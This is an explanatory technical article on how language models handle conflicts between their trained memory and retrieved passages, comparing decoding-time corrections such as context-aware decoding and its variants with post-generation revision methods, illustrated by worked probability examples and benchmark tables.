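# Revising a language model's answer after generation versus correcting it during decoding: two ways of handling knowledge conflicts

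## What is a knowledge conflict, and when can a system correct one?

A knowledge conflict is a contradiction between two answers that a language model could give to the same question. Usually one answer comes from the model's training and the other from a text in its prompt. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) report a typical case in *Accept or Repair*. They gave Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, a passage in which a program had changed the year that most of Ireland left the United Kingdom to 1971. When asked when Ireland gained its independence, the model answered 1922, the historical date. The test simulates a user who wants to know what the passage contains, such as an editor checking a manuscript or a clerk reading a contract with unusual terms, so it counts 1971 as correct.

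The 1922 came from the model's parametric knowledge, or memory, which is what it can state from its trained weights without seeing a text. The 1971 came from the passage, the text in the prompt that the model is meant to answer from. Here the researchers supplied the passage, but a deployed system usually fetches it from a document collection or the web, a setup called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Developers use RAG largely because facts change after training while the weights stay fixed, so some conflict between memory and passage is to be expected.

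A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it runs once over the prompt and the answer so far. This run, called a forward pass, produces a token distribution, which gives the probability of each possible next token. Software picks one token, appends it to the answer, and repeats the process. Suppose the model's vocabulary splits years into two tokens. Both 1922 and 1971 then begin with "19", so the conflict appears only at the next token, where the distribution might put 60% on "22" and 35% on "71". The passage has raised the probability of "71" from almost zero, but "22" is still more likely.

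### Three kinds of conflict

*Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, sorts conflicts by where the competing answers come from. In the Ireland case, the model's memory conflicts with a passage. Outside the laboratory, this happens either because the memory is out of date or because the passage contains misinformation. In an example of outdated memory from *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025), a model names Andy Jassy as chief executive of Amazon Web Services, while the passage names Matt Garman, who took over in June 2024.

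Passages can also contradict each other. A search for the country with the most football World Cups may return one page listing Brazil first with five titles and another listing Italy first with four. Liu and Roth cite a finding that 25% of unambiguous factual questions put to Google bring up conflicting evidence.

Finally, a model's memory can contradict itself, so that the model answers the same question differently when it is reworded. Xu and colleagues cite a 13% inconsistency rate for GPT-4 on commonsense questions. They attribute the problem mainly to contradictions in the training data and say that random token sampling makes it worse. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) still uses their classification of conflicts. Most of the evidence on correction, however, concerns conflicts between memory and a passage.

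### Faithful answers and true ones

The answer 1971 is correct only in the sense that it is faithful, meaning that it agrees with the passage. It is not factually accurate, meaning that it does not agree with the world. The accurate answer, 1922, contradicts the edited passage. When a document is reliable and current, a faithful answer is also accurate. Lee and colleagues, whose own method checks answers against the passage, warn that an answer supported by a passage is not necessarily true.

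Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, use factual accuracy as their standard and distinguish three states according to which source is right. The table adds the case where neither source is right.

| State | Memory | Passage | Effect of following the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Wrong (Jassy) | Right (Garman) | Repairs the answer |
| Resistance | Right (1922) | Wrong (1971) | Spoils the answer |
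| Agreement | Right (1922) | Right (1922) | None, if the method leaves the answer alone |
| Both wrong | Wrong (1916, say) | Wrong (1971) | Exchanges one error for another |

Sorting questions into these states requires knowing what each model remembers. Jiang and colleagues asked each model about every fact closed-book, meaning without a passage, in three different wordings. They counted the memory as right if all three answers were correct and wrong if all three were incorrect, and they set aside the rest as uncertain. The share of wrong memories ranged from 11.1% to 20.3% across four models, so the same passage can put one model in the correction state and another in the agreement state.

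They left out the case where the model's memory and the document are both wrong, because their method only shifts weight between the two. This case is not rare. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 questions, mostly about creative works and a third of them on obscure subjects. With no document in the prompt, the models answered between 40% and 62% correctly. The documents in the later trials gave a randomly drawn substitute answer, so by that count, more than a third of the questions set two wrong answers against each other, even for the best model.

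To correct a conflict factually, a system needs access to a source that has the right answer and a signal that identifies that source. If the model's memory and the passage are both wrong, the answer has to come from somewhere else. The system also isn't told at run time which of the two, if either, is correct. The task is much easier if the user only wants the answer to be faithful to the passage, because the system then only has to compare the two.

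In *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023) argue for a third option, in which the model reports both answers and leaves the decision to the user. GPT-3.5, their main test model, gave both answers correctly in 3% of cases with a plain prompt and in 57% with their best instructions. Because the model is old, these figures are weak evidence about current systems, but the proposal does not depend on them.

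### Building conflicts for a test

The altered date comes from NQ-Swap, a test set used throughout this literature. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) devised the procedure behind it in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They started with Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries with answers in Wikipedia passages. A program kept the questions whose answer was a person, date, number, organisation or location. It then replaced every mention of that answer in the passage with another answer of the same type from the dataset. One of their examples replaces Germany with Taiwan, so that the United States declares war on Taiwan in April 1917. NQ-Swap holds about 4,000 such items, according to *AdaCAD* (2024).

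This design is useful because it changes only one entity in the passage and keeps the question the same, so a tester can tell from the answer which source the model used. Lee and colleagues also ran a separate test with the unedited passages, which shows whether a method that helps on altered text makes answers worse on ordinary text.

An edited passage can still contain clues that its answer was changed. The altered Irish passage still places the break after the Irish War of Independence, so a model that has read about that war has some reason to doubt 1971. Longpre and colleagues had people check samples of 80 to 100 items. The new answer fitted its passage grammatically in 84% of cases, compared with 98% for the originals, and readers identified it as the answer in 82%, compared with 91%. A perfect score on such items is therefore not a realistic target.

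A more basic limit, as Jiang and colleagues point out, is that NQ-Swap contains no correction states, because the passage is always the altered source. When the model's memory is right, the item is a resistance case by the standard of accuracy, but the scoring rewards the model for following the passage. A high score therefore shows that a method makes a model follow its passage, not that the method distinguishes good passages from bad ones. The procedure also doesn't cover answers that are not named entities, or the partly true and partly outdated pages that a real search returns. Xu and colleagues make this last criticism of artificial conflicts in general.

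### Do models favour memory or the passage?

Published answers to this question differ widely, and much of the difference comes from the experiments. Longpre and colleagues found heavy reliance on memory in T5, a model they had trained to answer questions from one retrieved passage. On altered passages, the version trained on Natural Questions returned the original answer up to 20% of the time, and a version trained on news questions up to 75%. They summarised the tendency in a memorization ratio,

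M = p_o / (p_o + p_s),

where p_o is the share of original answers and p_s the share of substitutes. A model that gives the original on 20 items out of 100, the substitute on 50 and something else on 30 has a ratio of 20/70, or about 29%. The 30 stray answers drop out of the formula, although they are errors too. On questions seen in training, or with answers seen in training, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

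In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) used many passages per question and saw much less of this. When a quarter of the passages were altered, the model gave the original answer 67% of the time and the substitute 10%. When all of them were altered, it no longer gave the original answer and gave the substitute 68% of the time. Xu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the number of passages and to the fact that swapping a name can make a passage incoherent.

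In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) offer the task itself as a further explanation. They first identified claims that a model consistently stated as true, then wrote passages that contradicted those claims in plausible or absurd ways. For example, if a model attributed the grooves on the Martian moon Phobos to a boulder, a plausible passage might attribute them to the gravity of Mars, and an absurd one to a dance party. They then gave the model different tasks to do with the passages.

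GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when told to answer from its own knowledge and shown a passage that agreed with it. Its score fell to 71.8% when the passage contradicted that knowledge absurdly and to 33.7% when it did so plausibly. When told to use only the passage, the model scored about 31 points lower on absurd contradictions than on passages that agreed with its knowledge. So the passage influenced answers that should have come from memory, and memory influenced answers that should have come from the passage. Contradictions hardly affected the simpler task of copying out a sentence. An experiment that includes only one of the first two tasks will find only one of these biases.

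In Jeripity Venkata's trials, models were also less likely to adopt a document's answer if they had already stated their own in an earlier turn. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the document's answer 99.1% of the time when the document came alone and 85.1% of the time when the model had already answered. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 98.4% and 84.0%. Models that had already answered kept their answers more often on well-known facts than on obscure ones. Llama 4 Maverick switched to the document's answer on 85% of the obscure items and 54% of the famous ones.

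### Where a system can intervene

The survey *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes correction during training, during generation and after generation. For knowledge conflicts, it helps to add the prompt as a fourth place to act.

Developers can change the model's weights. When Longpre and colleagues mixed altered passages into the training data, the memorization ratio on training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. This method requires developers to have access to the model and to decide in advance that passages deserve trust.

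Changing the prompt takes less effort and can work surprisingly well. When Jeripity Venkata told five models to use only the document, they almost always did. When told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed the same documents 6% of the time and DeepSeek V3 71%. Instructions do not always work, as GPT-5.2's losses in the experiments by Sun and colleagues show. Those experiments used longer and sometimes absurd passages, whereas each of Jeripity Venkata's documents was a single confidently worded sentence, which may explain why the models followed them so consistently when told to.

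Decoding-time correction leaves the model's weights unchanged and adjusts the token distribution at each step, before the software picks a token. Its main form, contrastive decoding, typically compares the distributions with and without the passage and favours tokens that the passage made more likely. On the Ireland question, contrastive decoding produced the answer 1971. It needs the logits, the scores from which a model's probabilities are computed, and Jiang and colleagues note that their method cannot be used with services that return only text.

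Revision-based methods correct a draft only once it is complete. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) describes the process as an initial response, feedback on it, and a refinement. The survey identifies the bottleneck as feedback, meaning finding out what is wrong. The refiner, the model that rewrites the draft, can be the model that wrote it or a different one. Some developers train a model to make such revisions, which also changes its weights.

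The basic difference between decoding and revision is the information each can use. In the two-token illustration, a decoder acts when the answer so far is "19". It has to adjust the probabilities of "22" and "71", perhaps using two prompts. Those probabilities reflect how strongly the passage influences the next token, not whether the passage is true. A reviser has a whole claim, that Ireland gained its independence in 1922. It can search the passage for that date, fail to find it and substitute 1971. It can also check the claim against other sources and find that the passage is wrong.

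Despite that advantage, a refiner takes extra time and may keep its draft answer even when a document contradicts it. In Jeripity Venkata's trials, most of the models followed a contradicting document less often after an earlier answer, and a draft in the prompt resembles that answer. Correction during decoding happens before there is a finished answer.

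## How does decoding-time correction work, and when does it damage answers?

Most decoding-time methods for knowledge conflicts build on context-aware decoding (CAD), which Shi, Han and colleagues published in 2024. CAD is a form of contrastive decoding that favours the tokens the passage makes more likely. This pushes the answer away from the model's memory and towards the passage, regardless of which is right.

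### Context-aware decoding, token by token

For every token of the answer, the system runs the model twice. One forward pass reads the question, the passage and the answer so far, and gives the distribution p_ctx. The other reads the same text without the passage and gives p_mem, which shows what the model would write from memory. CAD combines them:

q(y) ∝ p_ctx(y) × (p_ctx(y) / p_mem(y))^α

Here y is a candidate for the next token. The fraction measures how much the passage raises or lowers y's probability, and the developer chooses α to set how much that change counts. The sign ∝ means that each result must still be divided by the sum of all the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. With α = 0, the formula gives ordinary decoding with the passage. The software picks a token from q and appends it to both prompts.

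The Ireland question shows the effect. To keep the arithmetic short, treat each year as one token, treat all other tokens together as a third, and assume these probabilities:

| | 1922 | 1971 | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the passage, p_mem | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| With the passage, p_ctx | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Result for α = 1, p_ctx² / p_mem | 0.31 | 3.20 | 0.07 |
| New probability, q | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.02 |

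The passage makes 1971 eight times as likely as it was without the passage, but 1922 is still more likely, so ordinary decoding outputs 1922. CAD boosts 1971 because of that increase and outputs it instead. This corrects the answer for an editor who wants to know what the manuscript contains.

Now suppose the user wants the historical date. The arithmetic is the same, because the formula has no term for whether the passage is true. Ordinary decoding would have given the right answer despite the false passage, but CAD changes it to a wrong one.

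In tests on altered passages, CAD made a model give the passage's answer much more often. Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal (2025), in *CoCoA*, ran CAD with α = 1 on NQ-Swap, where only the passage's answer counts as correct. They measured exact match, the percentage of answers identical to the reference answer apart from details such as capital letters. Llama 3 8B scored 47.8 with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, and 77.9 with CAD.

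In another test, on a sample of questions from NQ-Swap and NQ-Synth, CAD raised Llama 3 70B's score on NQ-Swap from 51.6 to 79.6 but lowered it on NQ-Synth from 88.2 to 64.0. NQ-Synth passages contain the model's own closed-book answer, so memory and passage agree and there was nothing for CAD to correct.

### Varying the strength

A fixed α corrects every token with the same strength, including punctuation. Three later methods try to correct strongly only where the two distributions disagree.

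AdaCAD replaces α with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between p_mem and p_ctx, recalculated for each token. This divergence measures how far the two distributions are from their average. It is 0 when they are identical and reaches its maximum of log 2 when they have no token in common. In the example it is about 0.10 in natural logarithms, so AdaCAD uses a tenth of CAD's strength. The resulting probabilities are 0.45 for 1922 and 0.46 for 1971, so the answer still flips, but narrowly.

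COIECD, by Yuan and colleagues, sorts the candidate tokens into two groups at each step. It compares each token's surprise given the passage, −log p_ctx(y), with the entropy of p_mem, the average surprise expected from memory. Tokens whose surprise is close to this entropy count as free of conflict. With the usual setting of α = 1, these tokens keep their probability given the passage, apart from the final normalization, and the others get the full CAD adjustment.

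CoCoA, the method of Khandelwal and colleagues, uses three signals. One is the Rényi divergence, a measure of disagreement that they set to be sensitive to unlikely tokens. Another is the entropy gap, meaning how much more certain the model becomes when it reads the passage. The last is the margin m between the two most likely tokens in p_ctx. Together they determine a weight λ between 0 and 1, and the output is

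q(y) ∝ p_mem(y)^(1−λ) × p_ctx(y)^λ

Khandelwal and colleagues describe λ as moving towards 1 when the conflict is strong and the passage gives a clear answer, but in their printed formula more disagreement lowers λ. With their settings, the formula simplifies to λ = σ(5 log m − divergence − entropy gap), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1 and the divergence measures disagreement. In the Ireland example, m is only 0.10 and λ is almost exactly 0, so the formula returns the memory's distribution, which is what the model would produce without the passage.

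Jiang and colleagues read CoCoA's published program and found that it also works differently, fixing λ at 0.5 and then adding a CAD-style push. Whether CoCoA favours the model's memory or the passage therefore depends on which version a developer uses.

### One formula for the whole family

Jiang and colleagues showed that all of these methods are cases of one expression:

q(y) ∝ p_mem(y)^(1−τ) × p_ctx(y)^τ

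At τ = 0, this gives the model's memory-only distribution, and at τ = 1 it gives ordinary decoding with the passage. Between 0 and 1, the method interpolates, so the odds between any two tokens stay between those from memory and those with the passage. Above 1, it extrapolates. The exponent on p_mem becomes negative, and the odds move beyond those from either prompt, with no upper limit. CAD is the case τ = 1 + α. COIECD is an exception because it uses τ = α for some tokens and τ = 1 + α for others within the same step.

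| Method | τ in the example | 1922 | 1971 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory alone; CoCoA as printed | 0 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary decoding with the passage | 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| AdaCAD | 1.10 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| CoCoA as programmed | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| CAD, α = 1 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.89 |

Somewhere between ordinary decoding and AdaCAD, the answer changes. To find the exact point, take the logarithm of the odds of 1922 against 1971. From memory, the odds are 0.80 to 0.05, or 16, and the logarithm is 2.77. With the passage, they are 0.50 to 0.40, or 1.25, and the logarithm is 0.22. In the common formula, this log-odds falls in a straight line as τ grows:

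log-odds = (1 − τ) × 2.77 + τ × 0.22

It reaches zero at τ = 2.77 / (2.77 − 0.22), or about 1.09. Jiang and colleagues call this value the reversal threshold. Each pair of tokens has its own threshold, unless the passage leaves the odds between them unchanged.

When p_ctx already favours the passage's answer, the threshold is below 1 and ordinary decoding gives that answer. Extrapolation (τ above 1) is needed only when the model still gives the memory's answer a higher probability with the passage in context. A τ slightly above the threshold may then be enough, as it is here, and CAD's τ of 2 is far higher. Extrapolation also does the most harm in these cases if the passage is false, because ordinary decoding would have kept the true answer.

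### Measuring repair and damage separately

NQ-Swap cannot show this trade-off, because a method scores well on it by always following the passage. Jiang and colleagues therefore built TriState-Bench. They collected 6,471 facts about people, places and scientific terms, and paired each fact with two passages, one giving the right answer and one giving a plausible wrong answer. They then sorted the facts by what each model reliably knew and drew 400 items per model for each of the three states: correction, resistance and agreement.

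The experiments used Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 2 13B. All four are base models, meaning they were not trained to follow instructions, and all are small and old by current standards. The table gives exact-match scores for the two models at the ends of the range. The true answer counts as correct in every column.

| Method | Llama 3 8B: correction | resistance | agreement | Qwen2.5 7B: correction | resistance | agreement |
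|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | 2.0 | 91.5 | 91.0 | 0.0 | 74.3 | 74.3 |
| Greedy, with passage | 59.5 | 4.5 | 64.8 | 89.5 | 1.0 | 86.0 |
| CAD, α = 1 | 21.8 | 0.8 | 21.3 | 25.8 | 0.3 | 36.3 |
| COIECD | 30.3 | 1.8 | 35.0 | 65.8 | 0.5 | 56.8 |
| AdaCAD | 51.5 | 3.3 | 48.5 | 81.3 | 0.8 | 82.3 |
| CoCoA | 31.3 | 1.0 | 30.0 | 26.5 | 0.3 | 30.8 |
| Interpolation, τ = 0.5 | 40.8 | 42.5 | 89.3 | 31.3 | 12.5 | 85.5 |
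| Adaptive Regime Routing | 75.0 | 33.3 | 76.8 | 85.8 | 15.8 | 88.3 |

In the resistance state, all four earlier contrastive methods scored below 3.5 on all four models. Greedy decoding scored only slightly higher, between 1.0 and 5.3. The false passage alone removed nearly all the correct answers that the models gave without it, which left few for contrastive decoding to remove. The models resisted the passage far less here than on NQ-Swap, where Llama 3 8B failed to give the passage's answer about half the time. The number of correct answers CAD can remove depends on how many the model would still give with the passage in the prompt.

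The correction column is more surprising because it covers the case CAD was designed for, in which the model's memory is wrong and the passage is right. CAD still scored 38 points below greedy decoding on Llama 3 8B and 64 points below it on Qwen2.5. The reversal threshold explains why CAD had little to gain. On most of these items, the model had already accepted the passage and answered correctly at τ = 1. The threshold does not explain the losses, since pushing the model further towards a correct passage should not change a correct answer.

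### How strong contrast garbles text

The losses come from tokens unrelated to the conflict, whose probabilities the contrast also changes. For example, it can shift the odds between stopping and continuing. Suppose Llama has just written the correct answer, "Sudan". With the passage in the prompt, it would stop with probability 0.6 and continue with probability 0.3. Without the passage, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.1. CAD with α = 1 gives stopping a score of 0.6² / 0.6 = 0.6 and continuing a score of 0.3² / 0.1 = 0.9, so the model keeps writing after the correct answer.

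When Jiang and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B which country has the most pyramids, it answered "Sudan" at τ = 0.75. At τ = 2, it went on to copy the passage's sentence about the number of pyramids. Such an answer contains the right fact but fails an exact-match test.

Qwen2.5 7B had the opposite problem. Contrast made it more likely to stop early, so it cut names short. It answered "Greenland" for the Greenland shark and "Alexander" for Alexander Fleming, which are wrong by any standard.

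Mistral 7B produced rows of underscores and scraps of web pages. Here the cause is division by very small numbers. If a junk token has a probability of 1% with the passage and 0.001% without it, CAD gives it a score of 0.0001 / 0.00001 = 10, higher than the 3.2 for 1971 in the example, although the model considered the token very unlikely under both prompts. When τ rose from 0.75 to 2, exact match in the agreement state, where there was no conflict, fell from 82% to 21% for Llama 3 8B, from 87% to 36% for Qwen2.5 and from 81% to 25% for Mistral.

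A method that only interpolates cannot produce this kind of junk, because a token that is less likely than another under both prompts is also less likely in the mixture. *Grounded Decoding* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) uses this property. Its second prompt omits the question instead of the documents. The method then interpolates between the two distributions, which draws the answer towards text that the documents make likely without dividing by the memory's probabilities. It also gives the documents less weight when the search system rates them as less relevant. This protects against poor search results more than against misinformation, because a relevant document can still be false.

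### A gate that compares confidence

Interpolation is also limited, because raising τ improves one state and worsens the other. As τ rose from 0 to 0.75, Llama 3 8B's score rose from 2% to 71% in the correction state but fell from 92% to 18% in the resistance state. Each item flips at its own threshold, but when τ is high enough for the model to accept most true passages, the model also accepts most false ones. Improving both states requires a different τ for different cases.

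Jiang and colleagues' Adaptive Regime Routing (ARR) sets the direction of the correction at each token by comparing the highest probability in p_ctx with the highest in p_mem. If the model is more confident with the passage, ARR extrapolates with τ = 1 + s. Otherwise it moves back towards memory with τ = 1 − s. The strength s is again the Jensen–Shannon divergence, scaled to run from 0 to 1.

In the Ireland example, the highest probability is 0.50 with the passage and 0.80 without it, so ARR shifts the answer towards the model's memory. With s at about 0.14, τ is 0.86, and 1922 leads by 0.57 to 0.32. That answer is right for a user who wants the historical date but wrong for the editor.

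Across the four base models, ARR scored between 15.75 and 33.25 in the resistance state, several times the score of any earlier contrastive method. Most of this gain comes from the choice of direction. With s fixed at 0.5 and the gate kept, Qwen2.5 averaged 59.9 over the three states, compared with 63.3 for the full method and 54.8 for AdaCAD. False passages still do a lot of damage with ARR. Llama 3 8B answered 91.5% of the resistance questions correctly without a passage, but it lost almost two thirds of those correct answers when given a false one.

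The benchmark may also favor the gate. A fact counted as known only if the model kept giving the right answer under repeated random sampling, so the model was confident about it. A fact counted as unknown if the model kept missing the right answer, even if its guesses varied, and varied guesses mean low confidence. The gate would treat a firmly learned but outdated fact, such as the name of a former chief executive, as correct knowledge. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a single number is a crude measure of credibility and ignores the source.

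ARR sometimes damages ordinary answers too. It lowered Qwen2.5 7B's score on Natural Questions with unaltered passages from 60.4 to 48.4. It raised the instruction-tuned Llama 2 13B's score by 10.5 points in the resistance state but lowered it by 17.8 in the correction state.

A developer who knows which source deserves trust does not need such a gate. The method in *Parameters vs. Context* finds tokens on which the passage makes the model less certain, and changes their probabilities with one adjustable setting that can favor either the passage or the model's memory. On Llama 3 8B, it moved the share of answers that came from memory from 42.1% down to 9.9% or up to 71.9%. The strength and direction of the correction are easy to control, but it is hard to know which direction is right for a given question.

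### Why published results disagree

Khandelwal and colleagues report that CoCoA raised Llama 3 8B's average over six question sets from 60.4 with greedy decoding to 71.7. When Jiang and colleagues reran CoCoA, it lowered the same model's average over five sets from 35.4 to 23.5, so at least one of these results does not fairly represent the method.

Two other groups ran some of the same decoders: Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding*, and Ma, Zhang and Nie (2026), in *CoRect*. All four groups used TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions with unaltered evidence, and some version of Llama 3 8B.

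| Test | Version of Llama 3 8B | Greedy | CAD | AdaCAD | CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khandelwal and colleagues | Base | 85.7 | 40.2 | 82.5 | 90.4 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Base | 88.6 | 55.8 | 86.3 | – |
| Jiang and colleagues | Base | 54.4 | 18.6 | 51.3 | 39.0 |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | Instruction-tuned | 64.0 | 52.3 | 61.5 | 68.7 |
| Ma and colleagues | Instruction-tuned | 80.3 | 81.2 | 80.3 | – |
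| Jiang and colleagues | Instruction-tuned | 37.0 | 8.9 | 30.2 | 18.2 |

Scores in the greedy column differ by more than 30 points, even though greedy decoding involves no contrast. The choice of questions cannot explain all of that gap. On TabMWP, a set of arithmetic problems about tables, Khandelwal and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues used the same 1,000 problems, tables and base model, yet greedy decoding scored 52.2 in one paper and 29.5 in the other. Their prompts have almost identical wording, but one puts the passage before the instruction and the other puts it after. The remaining possible explanations are this difference in order, how the software extracts an answer from the output, and details of the scoring.

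The scoring rule can strongly affect results. In the rerun, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B averaged 1.4 with greedy decoding because it answered in full sentences and the software compared the whole first line with a short reference answer. A method that makes answers longer will score lower under this rule than under a lenient one.

Strict scoring does not fully explain CAD's losses. When Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether each answer was right, CAD still lost 33 points on TriviaQA. In the rerun on Natural Questions, CAD also lowered Llama 3 8B's score by about 17 points on a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words.

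For CoCoA, the correction strength is the more serious issue. The two groups list the same settings, but the printed formula and the program use them differently. On Llama 2 13B, the rerun's CoCoA scores in all three states are identical to those for CAD with α = 0.5, which is equivalent to a fixed τ of 1.5. So on that model, at least, the rerun tested a fixed correction strength, not an adaptive one. On Mistral 7B, CoCoA scored 55.5 in the correction state and CAD with α = 0.5 scored 87.0, so the two must also differ in some other way on that model.

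The original gains are also hard to reconcile with the published formula. Khandelwal and colleagues report that Llama 3 8B's score on NQ-Swap rose from 47.8 to 79.2. The formula only interpolates, so it can't rank the passage's answer above the memorized one when the model prefers the memorized one both with and without the passage. Correcting those cases requires τ above 1. The program that produced these results probably extrapolated, and it is unclear how it avoided the losses that the other extrapolating methods suffered. Until someone reproduces the scores with a program that matches the description, CoCoA's gains on ordinary questions are weak evidence.

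The results for CAD are more consistent. At α = 1, it seriously damaged base models' answers on unaltered TriviaQA passages in three tests. For instruction-tuned models, the results on TriviaQA range from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 8, and Ma and colleagues found that CAD raised the average of all four of their models. Milder contrast is safer only for some models. With α = 0.25, Mistral 7B stayed within about a point of greedy decoding in the correction and agreement states, while Llama 3 8B lost 15 and 23 points respectively. AdaCAD never lost more than 7 points on TriviaQA. Developers need to test any of these methods on the model and prompt they will actually use, with questions where memory and passage agree as well as ones where they conflict.

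### Leaving sound answers alone

If contrast helps only in a minority of cases, a system can try to switch it off in the rest. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) focuses on what it calls neutral regression, in which a model that already had the right answer loses it because of a passage that adds nothing useful. In one example, the model already has Michael Gambon as the actor who took over the role of Dumbledore, and the passage also names Gambon, but CAD, AdaCAD and CoCoA all output Richard Harris, the actor he replaced.

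Their method, No-Worse CAD, chooses among three distributions at each token:

1. If p_mem and p_ctx are nearly the same, and the leading token in p_mem has a clear margin over the next, the system uses p_mem unchanged.
2. Otherwise, if the leading token in p_ctx has a clear margin, the system uses p_ctx unchanged.
3. If neither condition holds, the system falls back on a contrastive method, by default CoCoA.

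The first rule guarantees that, with greedy decoding, the output is exactly what the model would have written without the passage, provided the rule applies at every token. CAD has no such guarantee, because it changes the probabilities whenever the two distributions differ at all. The guarantee is narrower than the method's name suggests. It keeps the model's remembered answer whether or not that answer is true, and it no longer holds once a misleading passage moves the distribution far enough.

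Tao and Agrawal tested the method on three instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Ministral 3 8B, using 900 questions. For 300 questions, the passage restated an answer the model already knew. For another 300, the model knew the answer but the passage contained a similar, wrong detail, such as a neighbouring year. For the last 300, the model was wrong without the passage and right with it. No-Worse CAD had the best overall average of the decoders tested on all three models.

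The choice of questions favours this method, however. In every group, either memory alone or ordinary decoding with the passage gives the right answer, so a method that switches between them could get every question right. For the known answers, the testers also required a wide margin in p_mem, one of the signals the gate uses. The more general finding is that the third rule rarely applied. The method mostly chose between two plain distributions, as expected from the reversal threshold when the model already favours the passage's answer.

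Zhou and colleagues' Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding chooses a decoding method once for the whole answer. It relies on the model's attention weights, which show how strongly each new token draws on earlier parts of the text. A small classifier, trained on examples with and without conflicts, uses the balance between attention to the passage and attention to the answer so far to predict whether there is a conflict. The system uses greedy decoding if the classifier predicts no conflict, and otherwise uses a form of CAD whose α varies with the same attention scores. At the paper's settings, α stays between 0.5 and 1, so the contrast is never mild.

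ConflictKG, a test set built for the method, contains 4,466 items in which a language model wrote passages around true or altered facts from Wikidata, a public database. The classifier was right 84.7% of the time. With Llama 2 7B, the full method answered 81.1% of the items correctly, compared with 66.0% for greedy decoding. Random routing gave 71.5%, and sending every item to the contrastive path gave 78.6%. Routing therefore added 2.5 points, and the adjusted contrast accounted for most of the remaining gain over greedy decoding.

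One result shows that a model can misread a passage for reasons other than conflict. On items without an altered fact, the method raised Llama 3 8B's score from 77.5 to 85.0. Items on the greedy path keep their original answers, so the whole gain must come from items that the classifier sent to the contrastive path even though their passages were true. The classifier also depends on its training data. When it was trained on NQ-Swap and tested on ConflictKG, accuracy fell from 81.1 to 76.9. ConflictKG counts the altered fact as correct, so a good score again shows faithfulness to the passage rather than factual accuracy.

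### Editing the model's internal state

Some methods act during generation but before the model has computed its probabilities. Each layer of a language model adds its result to an internal state, and the last step computes the logits from that state. Ma and colleagues translated the state after each layer into a prediction for the next token. In 282 of 500 conflict cases, the passage's answer ranked first at some layer but not at the end. Their method, CoRect, selects a token that the passage makes more likely and that the model's attention also supports. It then identifies the layers that push this token down and cancels that part of their contribution, without changing the weights. On NQ-Swap, CoRect raised the score of the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B from 60.7 to 79.3, about the same as CAD's 80.1. Its average over six question sets was 68.5, compared with 66.6 for CAD and 63.1 for greedy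 decoding. The method needs access to the model's internal states as well as its logits. Because it uses the passage to choose the target token, it restores a false answer as readily as a true one.

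## How does a system find and rewrite a conflicting claim after the answer is written?

Suppose a model has read the altered Irish passage and drafted this answer: "Most of Ireland left the United Kingdom in 1922, after the Irish War of Independence." A typical revision-based system would then take these steps:

1. Split the draft into claims, here one about the date and one about the war.
2. Find evidence for each claim.
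3. Run a support check, which tests whether the evidence backs the claim. The passage backs the claim about the war but contradicts the date.
4. Edit the claims that fail, here by changing 1922 to 1971.
5. Check the edited text, then return it or go through the steps again.

If the system checked the draft against a good encyclopedia instead of the passage, it would keep 1922.

### Four early designs

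*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) checks a draft against web sources and changes as little of it as possible. A language model writes search questions about the draft, and the system keeps the most relevant web snippet for each question. If the draft and the snippet imply different answers, the model edits the draft to match the snippet. For example, one draft credited the song "If She Knew What She Wants" to Henry Roth. The snippet credited Jules Shear, and the model changed only the name. The system discards very large edits. When RARR edited answers to Natural Questions, the share of sentences fully supported by evidence rose from 35% to 43%. An earlier editor, EFEC, reached 48% but preserved the draft's intent in only 16% of cases, compared with 90% for RARR.

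*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili et al., 2023) has a model check its draft by writing and answering questions about it. In the main version, the model answers each question in a separate prompt that leaves out the draft, so it cannot copy its earlier mistake. For example, a model listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, but when asked separately where she was born, it answered Chicago. Only about 17% of the names Llama 65B gave on such lists were correct, but it answered about 70% of the individual questions correctly. In biographies, the method raised the share of supported facts from 56% to 71% and reduced the average number of facts from 16.6 to 12.3, which means each biography lost about half a supported fact and almost four unsupported ones on average. The method cannot detect an error if the model repeats it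 when answering the separate question.

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) gave the model outside tools for checking its draft. For factual questions, the model searched Google and could criticize and rewrite its answer up to three times. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, this raised ChatGPT's exact-match score from 32.7 to 40.3. When the model had to supply its own evidence instead of searching, the score reached only 33.1. With an older model, text-davinci-003, criticism without search lowered the score on another question set from 44.2 to 42.0.

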